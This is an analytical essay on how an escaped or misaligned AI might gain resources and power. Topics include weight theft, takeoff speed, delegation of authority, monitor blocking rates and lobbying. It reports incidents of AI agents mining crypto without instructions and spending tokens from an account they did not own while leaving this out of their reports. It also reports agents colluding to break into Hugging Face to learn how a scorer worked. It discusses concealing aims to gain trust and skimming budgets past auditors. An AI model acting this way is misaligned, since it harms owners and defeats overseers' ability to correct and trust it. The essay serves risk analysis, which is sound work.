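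Theft of computing power is harder to judge from benchmark scores. A hacked computer replaces a rented one only if the model can keep using it without the owner noticing. A convincing test would measure how much computing power a system could keep, and for how long, in a simulated network with competent defenders. If the system could keep enough to run itself, its income would no longer limit its growth.

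## How fast capabilities rise and how long wealth takes to build

An AI that has to pay for its computing power needs time to save, and a faster takeoff leaves it less time. If roughly human-level AI leads to superintelligence within weeks, a system that started with a few thousand dollars will still be about as poor at the end. If the transition takes ten years, the same system might become rich.

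### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose an AI starts with savings *S* and wants to reach a level of wealth *W*, which rises along with everyone else's. If its savings grow each year by a factor *g* relative to everyone else's, the number of years it needs is

*t* = log(*W* / *S*) / log(*g*)

The growth of an AI's savings matters only relative to the growth of everyone else's. If its savings grow by 50 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 25 per cent, *g* is 1.5/1.25, or 1.2, so its savings grow by 20 per cent a year relative to theirs. If both grow at the same rate, *g* is 1, the logarithm of *g* is zero and the AI never catches up.

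The table applies the formula to an AI that starts with a ten-thousandth of the wealth it wants. The last three columns show how much its wealth would grow relative to everyone else's during takeoffs of different lengths.

| Growth relative to everyone else | Time to close the gap | Gain in one month | Gain in one year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 97 years | 0.8% | 10% | 2.6-fold |
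| Doubling every year | 13 years | 6% | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Tenfold every year | 4 years | 21% | 10-fold | Gap closed |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 2-fold | 4,096-fold | Gap closed |

In a takeoff of a few weeks, none of the growth rates in the table would bring the AI close to its target. In a takeoff of one year, an AI that doubled its relative wealth every month would get about two-fifths of the way. In a takeoff of ten years, one that doubled it every year would get only a tenth of the way. So when takeoff is fast, what the AI has at the start matters much more than how well it invests.

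A smaller target takes less time to reach, but not proportionally less. Increasing money a hundredfold takes half as long as increasing it ten-thousandfold, because it takes half as many doublings. Renting a thousand chips for a month costs about $2 million. An AI starting with $20,000 would need nearly seven years to reach that sum if its money doubled every year, and nearly seven months if it doubled every month.

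The formula also assumes a constant growth rate, which probably overstates how fast an AI could build wealth. Doubling $20,000 is much easier than doubling $200 million, because small opportunities run out. For example, AI agents that stole from vulnerable smart contracts in simulation could take no more than the contracts held.

### What an escaped system takes with it

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that cash is a poor measure of what an escaped AI starts with. In his example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha begins with somewhere between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources. People sometimes expect Alice to outgrow Alpha by avoiding the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to keep an AI safe and obedient, but the tax would apparently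 have to be enormous for that to happen.

Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. He writes that even if unethical methods gave the employee twice the fund's growth rate, catching up would take 13 years. In the table, 13 years is the time for yearly doubling, so the claim holds only if the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's. A reader pointed out that catching up takes far longer if "twice the growth rate" means that the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the employee 10. It would then take nearly two centuries.

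However, the employee also knows the trading strategies that let the fund beat the market, which is what makes it valuable. Other funds would pay to know them. Xu suggests that the employee might take closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than 0.01 per cent. Similarly, Alice consists of its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and these account for much of Alpha's value.

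To estimate the price of Alice's weights, Xu imagines a rival company, Beta, that wants to enter the market. He supposes that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the available profits, and that Beta would win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. The weights would then be worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to Beta. (Xu's own upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving.) If Alice doubled its relative wealth every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in a little over four years starting from $50 billion, or in five months starting from $750 billion.

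These figures are what the weights would be worth to Beta, but Beta might pay much less. One reader doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits, since two companies with nearly the same product can keep undercutting each other until they barely cover their costs. Beta would also risk lawsuits and losing customers who didn't want to rely on a stolen AI. And once Beta had the weights, it could refuse to pay, because Alice couldn't sue. But Alice might not mind much, because it would be running on the computers of a large company that had reason to hide it from Alpha.

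Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Xu quotes, gives a reason to expect very large investment in such a model. If a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that transformed the economy, and made huge profits in the meantime. Investors who expect this will bid up the price of chips and researchers until a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost, not thirty. By this reasoning, an early human-level system would be very valuable but have rivals only months behind. Alice would have to sell quickly, before a successor made its weights obsolete.

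Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much of an AI company's value lies beyond the assets on its balance sheet. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the stock market valued the company at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) puts its total assets at $147 billion at the end of June. Adding the $79 billion raised in the share sale brings that to about a ninth of the market value. Most of the rest presumably reflects the profits investors expect from its models, staff, customers and computing contracts. A model that escaped would take only itself, so Xu's comparison supports a large starting fortune, but not one near the value of the company.

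Other readers objected to measuring power in resources at all, because Alpha might officially control money that its own copy of Alice was secretly using for Alice's benefit. One reader cited Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered much larger populations with small forces. If such cases are a good guide, the ten-thousandfold gap greatly exaggerates Alice's disadvantage. But Cortés and Pizarro depended on thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight, and an AI that needed allies might have to pay them.

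### Why a fast takeoff cuts both ways

A fast takeoff gives an AI less time to save, but it may also raise the return on its savings. Real interest rates, which are the returns on lending after inflation, are therefore one way to measure the speed of takeoff, because firms will pay more to borrow when investing lets them grow faster. The idea comes from a scenario called the market singularity, in which no AI or company jumps far ahead and firms improve by buying one another's services and reinvesting their profits. If real rates never exceeded 50 per cent a year, that might indicate a fairly slow takeoff, lasting perhaps decades.

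An interest rate of 50 per cent would be very high by today's standards, but if everyone else can earn it too, an AI can catch up only by earning more than the market. Interest rates would also be a poor warning of a takeoff inside a single laboratory, because lenders can't respond to a discovery they don't know about.

The same scenario includes a simple model of how wealth might pass to AIs. Suppose people own everything at the start and reinvest all their income, while AIs keep a fraction *a* of all growth for themselves. They might do this by charging their owners for good work, or by taking the money. If total wealth grows by a factor of *M* during the takeoff, people end up with a share of

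*M*<sup>−*a*</sup>

If AIs keep a tenth of the growth and the economy grows a thousandfold, people end up with about half of all wealth. In this model, AIs would reach that point after about ten doublings of the economy, whether each took a year or a month. So AIs as a group wouldn't necessarily stay poor in a fast takeoff, though people would have much less time to notice what was happening and change the rules. The model is less relevant to a lone fugitive AI, which might have no share in the fastest-growing businesses.

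How high returns could go depends on how AI affects research and industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, expects a "technology explosion" once AI systems can do most of the mental work of research. It estimates that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human researchers. Fitting a century's progress into a decade would require total research effort to roughly double every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year after AI matches human researchers. Even allowing for slow experiments and ideas that get harder to find, the paper considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

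Physical production would speed up later, once robots could build more robots and factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, which matches Forethought's estimate for robots. Growth would be slower at first because, as Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out, robot output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

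Early claims on scarce goods could be very profitable during these changes. The Forethought paper predicts that leading companies or countries will secure minerals, chip materials and sites for power stations before others realise how important they are. An AI could do the same with compute. If chips became ten times as valuable relative to everything else, an AI that had put all its savings into them early would shrink a ten-thousandfold gap to a thousandfold one. An AI that doubled its relative wealth every year would need more than three years to shrink the gap that much. But the AI that invested in chips would have to own them, or hold a contract that the supplier still honoured after the price had risen tenfold.

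Faster growth also makes the same delay a bigger disadvantage. Suppose two actors follow the same path, but one is three months late. If wealth doubles once a year, the leader has 19 per cent more than the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader has twice as much, and if it doubles every month, eight times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about countries and companies, and it applies to escaped AIs too. An escaped copy that no longer received its developer's improvements would probably fall behind, even if its savings were growing quickly.

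Overall, a fast takeoff favours a system that already has something valuable at the start, such as weights that a rival wants or a position inside a leading developer. For a system that starts with only a small bank balance, higher returns probably wouldn't make up for having less time to build wealth.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

AI developers already use their models heavily to build the next ones. In a revised filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Models can also work on longer tasks. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reported that the length of AI research tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Time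 Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Some later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. By May, the best models had reached tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down.

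None of this shows that research as a whole is going much faster, and Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. Coding can speed up a lot without research speeding up as much, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding took 40 per cent of the time on a research project. If AI reduced that to nothing, the project would still take 60 per cent as long as before, so it would go about 1.7 times as fast. The pace would double only if coding had originally taken at least half the time, or if AI also sped up other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. Anthropic's workforce also grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September, though many of the new employees may not work on research.

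How fast capabilities rise depends partly on whether AI progress can sustain itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, it can if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of AI software, with the number of chips held constant. Each improvement then provides a larger or better AI workforce, which can produce the next improvement. Otherwise, progress slows down unless developers add more chips or people.

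Small differences here have large effects on the time available. Suppose AI software takes six months to double in quality, and consider how long it would take to improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings:

- If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, about two and a quarter years.
- If every doubling takes six months, five years.
- If each doubling takes 20 per cent more time than the one before, about thirteen years.

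An AI that doubled its relative wealth every year would multiply it by about five in the first case and by more than 8,000 in the last. Estimates from past software research don't settle which case is more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that AI-driven research will accelerate in this way. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a good chance of it but doesn't rule out the opposite.

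The speed of takeoff also depends partly on what developers choose to do. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. If every leading developer did this, an AI that had already escaped would have longer to save money and would fall behind newer models more slowly. But investigators would also have longer to find it, and developers longer to improve their defences.

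### How fast a lawful AI business has grown

Anthropic's revenue growth shows how quickly AI work can bring in money when a company has ample compute, legal standing and customers who trust it. The table uses run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures for the end of 2025 and May 2026 come from *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), and the last two come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

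| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9-fold | 3.8 months |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 5.2-fold | About 2 months |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.5-fold | About 7 months |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 1.14-fold | About 5 months |

Annual revenue rose almost as fast in earlier years, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. So revenue can grow about tenfold a year for at least a few years in a row. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold gap would close in four years.

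Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. Three more years at that rate would take its run rate from $81 billion to $81 trillion, most of the output of today's world economy. Growth already seems to be slowing. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report that relays figures from CNBC, puts quarterly revenue growth at 132 per cent, 144 per cent and then 47 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. Anthropic also cautions in its filing that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

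A company can also have high revenue and save none of it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and another of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its operating losses since the start of 2023 total nearly $13 billion. The net losses in the filing are much larger, mostly because of accounting changes that followed from the company's rising value. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure alone cost $8.9 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. An AI that earned and spent money in the same proportions would have saved nothing in nearly four years, despite one of the fastest rises in revenue on record.

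Investors' money allowed Anthropic to run at a loss. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are among its largest shareholders. Outside money can make a fortune grow much faster than investment returns can. One of Xu's readers gave the example of the asset manager BlackRock, whose funds grow partly from new clients' money. An escaped AI could seek investors only by hiding what it was or finding people who didn't care, and large investors usually check whom they deal with.

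The comparison with Anthropic might be too pessimistic for a small system in one respect, because growing from almost nothing is easier. Suppose an escaped AI earned $10,000 a month after expenses and increased that income tenfold every year. It would reach $100 million a year in just under three years, well within a slow takeoff. If takeoff took only one year, the AI would be earning $1.2 million a year by the end, enough to keep about 45 H100s running at $3 an hour each.

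## How much authority people hand to AI systems

An AI doesn't need much money of its own if people let it spend theirs. The critic in *Virtually every realistic “the AI takes over the world” story*, the 2024 forum exchange about Zoellner's post, thought people would probably give an AI a lot of control anyway. If so, a misaligned AI may never have to buy anything, because companies and governments will put it in charge of the things it needs. It would only have to do its job well and not reveal its aims while they give it more to run.

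### A ladder of authority

How much an AI would gain from having its own money depends on how much authority it already has.

| Rung | What the AI may do | Role of the AI's own money |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Make recommendations, while people decide and pay | Substitutes for authority, since it could buy what users would refuse to buy |
| Spending with approval | Prepare purchases that a person must confirm | Still substitutes for authority, since a person can refuse any purchase |
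| Spending alone within a limit | Buy without asking, up to a cap | Some money comes with the authority, but the AI would need its own for anything above the cap |
| Running a business unit | Hire, set prices and choose suppliers | Money comes with the authority, and the AI's own would mainly pay for things the company wouldn't allow |
| Directing research or public infrastructure | Decide how to use laboratories, chips or a power grid | Hardly matters for anything the AI already controls |

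An AI can have more access than authority, meaning it can do things nobody has allowed it to do. In a Washington Post column included in the AI Incident Database, Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins for grocery services to do the search, and those logins also let it place an order. It bought a carton, although he had asked only for advice.

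A spending limit works best when something other than the agent enforces it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes designs in which separate software checks each payment, for example against a maximum amount and a list of approved recipients. Without such checks, a single mistake can be very expensive. In February 2026, according to HODL FM, an agent that an OpenAI engineer had given $50,000 in cryptocurrency sent its entire token holding to a stranger.

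An AI that ran a business unit could control far more money than it was likely to earn on its own. Suppose the unit had a budget of $12 million a year. If the AI diverted 1 per cent, it would have $120,000 a year for its own purposes, as much as an independent AI that made $10,000 a month after expenses. It wouldn't need to find clients or open a bank account, though it would have to get the spending past the company's auditors.

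An AI with the most authority could assign chips to a project without paying for them. But authority usually covers only particular things. An AI that managed a power grid could do enormous damage by switching it off, but it couldn't exchange the grid for a biology laboratory. Money can be exchanged for many kinds of things, so even a very powerful AI might want some to get what its authority didn't cover.

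### Why firms delegate

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect people to hand over decisions to transformative AI. The paper defines this as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Each firm would gain by letting such a system decide, because this would cut costs, raise productivity and win market share. A firm that wanted to keep some decisions for its staff might have to hand those over too, because competitors that did so would be cheaper and faster.

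This pressure increases as AI gets faster. If an AI takes ten hours to do a job and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it, skipping the approval saves less than 2 per cent of the time. If a later model does the job in one minute, approval takes up ten of the eleven minutes, and a competitor that skips it works eleven times as fast. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that as long as slow human decisions hold back growth in the whole economy, somebody will be tempted to remove them. They think the pressure may be strongest in the armed forces.

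Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has sketched one possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would answer for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, and could check very little of it.

Firms have a reason to keep approving some purchases themselves, because an AI can make mistakes. Suppose it takes $20 of a manager's time to check a purchase, and one purchase in a hundred is a mistake that the manager would catch. Checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $2,000, so the firm should let the AI make small purchases alone and check the large ones. If the AI improves to one mistake in a thousand, the threshold rises to $20,000. A misaligned AI that was behaving well to gain trust would also have an excellent record, and the firm would raise its limit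 just as readily.

The firm would also tend to delegate more to its AI than is good for everyone else. If the AI helped take over the world, nearly all the harm would fall on people outside the firm, so the firm has little financial reason to consider that risk.

Growiec and Prettner present their account of delegation as background to a model of how much existential risk society should accept, and they don't test the account on data about firms. The account also leaves out some obstacles to delegation. Many countries require a licensed person to approve a prescription or certify a building, and competition can't weaken a rule that every competitor has to follow. The argument is therefore strongest in areas such as software, where few such rules apply and delay is expensive.

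### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI development is one of the few fields for which a company has published measurements of how much work AI leads. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It released the figure along with other measures of the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

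Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. "Leads" refers to AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. Anthropic said Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

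The scale measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much authority it has. Claude could "lead" a project that one manager had chosen and another could cancel. That authority is closer to spending alone within a limit than to directing research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that AI companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI work carries risks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may eventually let outsiders check the figures.

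Even this limited authority comes with a lot of computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If one H100 could run ten of them, renting enough chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $79 million a year. The agents don't have to earn that money, but they aren't free to use the chips as they like.

Software does most of the supervising. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The low blocking rate might mean that the agents rarely overstep, or that the monitor misses many cases where they do.

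Outside Anthropic, the evidence is less complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 4.5 per cent of all public code contributions on the hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. These figures indicate how much work people give the agent but don't measure how many of its decisions they check.

Payment companies are also preparing for agents that buy things. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that more than 60 organisations, including Visa, PayPal and Salesforce, back a payment standard that Google has built into its software for agents. MEXC has a commercial interest in crypto payments, and the number of backers doesn't show how much agents spend. Agents could use such systems to pay for computing power by the second or for data by the update, without a person seeing each charge. This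 makes it easier for an agent to spend on its own within a limit, but the money would normally still belong to the agent's owner.

### Money or access in the recent incidents

ROME, an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without instructions, comes closest to an AI seeking money. Its developers report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an ordinary security problem, but the alerts kept recurring and coincided with periods when ROME was running code. ROME had diverted some of the chips intended for training to mining, though its tasks didn't require it.

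The developers call such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for successful attempts. This doesn't explain what the mining was for. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME mined to get a higher score, but this is hard to reconcile with the developers' statement that the tasks didn't require mining. The article also suggests that ROME might have learned about mining from its training data, in which case it may have been copying something familiar. The mining is weak evidence of a long-term plan, because ROME already had the chips. Turning their output into coins would help it gain power only if it could keep the coins and later spend them on something more useful.

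On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype and looked for funds because it needed to pay a fee. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that the job included deploying smart contracts on a test network that charges fees in tokens with no monetary value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying it had supplied no funds and had not given the model permission to use an account it found. The model checked 362 addresses, picked an account with enough tokens and used them to pay the fee.

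The model had the authority to deploy the contracts but no budget for the fee, so money was the obstacle. It spent the tokens on the job and did not try to build up savings, and it reasoned that the tokens were worthless and effectively abandoned. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, OpenAI concluded that a model might decide for itself that an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent. The case doesn't show whether the model would have taken real money.

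The model's final report left out where the tokens came from. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, from Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September. The model may have deliberately concealed the source, but Tom's Hardware suggests that it had already justified its choice and saw no need to explain it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked alone began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*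 that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These agents sought access and information. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the test's automated scorer pass them anyway. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) also reported that they weren't pursuing a goal of their own choosing. The attack didn't help them, because many already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

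Still, a short-term aim led the agents to behave in ways people usually associate with long-term aims. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Others risked failing their own tests to get information for the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, though some refused. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot.

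The evidence about the agents' motives is imperfect. It comes largely from their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal set-up.

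The agents in these incidents had little authority, and they got the resources they used by exceeding it. The incidents therefore don't directly support the prediction that people will hand over control, but they do suggest that an AI with a minor job might get valuable resources without buying them if its access is too broad.

### Whether people can take authority back

People who give an AI authority can withdraw it. A manager could cancel the AI's company card, for example, but the AI would keep any property it owned itself, even after losing its job. A misaligned AI that expected people to become suspicious would therefore have reason to want money of its own, however much it controlled on their behalf.

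The contrast is less sharp for today's systems. They can't legally own anything, and they might lose savings held in someone else's name or in tokens that an issuer can freeze. If the law gave AIs property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, their savings would be safer. A government could still abolish those rights, but doing so would usually take longer than cancelling a card and would alarm other owners.

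OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can withdraw authority from capable systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says OpenAI paused access to an internal model that had behaved unexpectedly, then restored limited access with better monitoring. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated the main model responsible and paused some training of its latest models. It said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

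But OpenAI was late to withdraw the agents' authority. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, about seven weeks after one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. In between, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents used to communicate, and they were back online the same day. Withdrawing an AI's authority therefore achieves little unless people notice the problem in time and also cut off its access.

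Those who expect people to put AI in charge reply that dependence on AI will make withdrawing it too expensive. Suppose an AI brings a company $1 million a day and replacing it would take 90 days, so switching it off would cost $90 million. If a misaligned AI would do $1 billion of damage, switching it off is worthwhile only if the chance that it is misaligned is above 9 per cent. If the company depended on the AI less and could replace it in a day, a chance above 0.1 per cent would be enough.

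OpenAI's experience is a weak test of this reply, because the main model in the break-in was for internal research only and customers didn't rely on it. Competition can also discourage withdrawal. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that if one AI developer paused alone, this would only change who was in the lead. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover of decisions to be irreversible, because they think AI abilities will grow so much faster than human ones. However, people can switch off a system cleverer than they are unless it can stop them or they can't manage without it, and a gap in ability doesn't guarantee either.

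Dependence on AI in general also doesn't protect any particular AI. A company that couldn't operate without AI might still be able to replace one model with another overnight. The first model would be secure only if it were unusually hard to replace, though being replaced might not matter to it if its successor had the same goals. A model that expected a successor with different goals would have reason to use its authority while it could, perhaps by moving resources to people who would keep helping it. Money would then be useful as insurance against replacement, even if the AI already controlled far more than it could hope to own.

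Companies could measure how much they depend on their AI agents by switching them off for a day and recording what stops working and how long staff take to restore it. If a company's recovery time grew from hours to months, it would find dismissing a misaligned AI much harder, and the AI would have less need for savings as protection.

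## One dominant system or many competing ones

Savings protect an AI after dismissal only if somebody other than its former employer will accept them. If many actors own chips, power stations and factories, an AI that loses one supplier can offer its money to another. But if one actor controls them all, the money is worth whatever that actor chooses to give for it.

### Why prices need more than one owner

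Money will probably still matter once AI can do all the work, as long as many actors own things and trade with one another. Even a vastly richer economy would have limited energy, land and chips, and would need some way to decide who gets them. Prices do this based on how much each buyer would give up. If two AI companies want the same power station, the one that expects to make better use of it can offer more, and nobody has to compare their plans.

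A single system that planned all production wouldn't need to persuade anyone to sell. Soviet industry partly worked this way. A factory manager with plenty of roubles in the bank still couldn't get steel without an allocation from the planners. An AI planner might calculate prices internally to compare different uses of steel, but outsiders couldn't buy anything at those prices.

A dominant actor might also keep markets so that it doesn't have to plan everything itself, much as governments usually buy land they could seize. A weaker AI could then still buy ordinary goods, but the dominant actor could block any purchase that threatened it.

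The number of systems matters less than the number of different goals, because systems with the same goal could share their chips without paying one another.

If advanced AI has many owners, money could become more powerful than it is today. Money is now a poor substitute for talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has done far better. The best people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. But a company with an AI that was a brilliant engineer could run copies of it for anyone who paid for the chips. A misaligned AI with mediocre skills and a large fortune could therefore rent the skills it lacked, unless the hired system refused the job or its developer noticed what the customer was doing.

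### Buying influence

A rich AI among many rivals could also buy support. It could pay other AI systems for their work, hire people, fund political campaigns, or offer allies a share of the profits from a joint project. An AI that already controlled everything would have little reason to do any of this.

A simple contest model gives a rough idea of how much influence the money would buy. It assumes that each contestant's influence equals its share of everyone's spending. If an AI spends *x* and everyone else spends *T*, its influence is

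*x* / (*x* + *T*)

Suppose the AI spends $1 billion a year on lobbying the US federal government and everyone else spends $4.5 billion. It gets 1/5.5, or 18 per cent, of the influence. If ten AIs spend $1 billion each, they get 7 per cent apiece and 69 per cent together.

The $4.5 billion figure is about right for 2024. Quorum's *2025 U.S. Lobbying Trends* (2025) uses it, and Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* (2025) gives a slightly lower one from the watchdog group OpenSecrets. Bloomberg Government counted about $5.3 billion for 2025. These totals are approximate. Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) explains that lobbying firms report what each client pays them, and companies that lobby file similar reports, so a careless count could include the same money twice.

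How far an AI's money would go depends much more on the choice of contest than on the choice of year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI. An AI that cared only about AI policy could spend more than seven times that amount if it had $1 billion.

| Contest | Everyone else's spending | One AI spending $1 billion | Each of ten such AIs | All ten together |
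|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbying, 2024 | $4.5 billion | 18% | 7% | 69% |
| All federal lobbying, 2025 | $5.3 billion | 16% | 7% | 65% |
| Lobbyists' work on AI, 2025 | $0.13 billion | 88% | 10% | 99% |

The combined share helps the ten AIs only if they want the same thing. In the first contest, an AI would need seven of the others as allies to get more than half of the influence, and it might have to pay some of them. If it had already signed up six, the seventh could charge a great deal.

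Rivalry could also use up most of what the AIs hoped to gain. Suppose ten AIs compete only with one another for a prize worth $10 billion to each, and each spends the amount that is best for it given what the others spend. In the standard solution, each spends $900 million and gets a tenth of the prize, worth $1 billion, for a net gain of only $100 million. If all ten cut their spending by nine-tenths, they would get the same shares and save $810 million each, but any one of them could gain by secretly spending more. A cartel, like the one Claude formed in Andon Labs' vending-machine test, could therefore be worth a lot to them.

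Influence probably doesn't rise in proportion to lobbying spending. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported a total of $5.79 million in federal lobbying for July to September 2026. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's figure, which differs because the companies used different accounting methods. Meta spent more than any other technology company in the first quarter, at $7.1 million, or nearly $80,000 a day (Fortune, 2026). An AI that spent $1 billion a year would be spending at about 35 times Meta's rate. But these companies could easily afford to spend far more than they do, so they presumably doubt that it would buy much.

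Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that declared spending doesn't show that a company changed any decision. The model also leaves out votes, personal relationships and public opinion, which can defeat a well-funded campaign. It holds other people's spending constant, though a sudden extra billion dollars would probably prompt opponents to spend more. It also doesn't account for where the money comes from. Politicians who learned that a misaligned AI was paying their donors might turn against whatever it was lobbying for.

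### Losing influence without a plot

The balance of spending can also shift towards AI when no AI is trying to win a contest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through ordinary competition, without a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people influence economies, governments and cultures today. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. Others work because these systems need people. In the US, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have to attract workers and produce what people want. Governments similarly depend on citizens who work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this second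 kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

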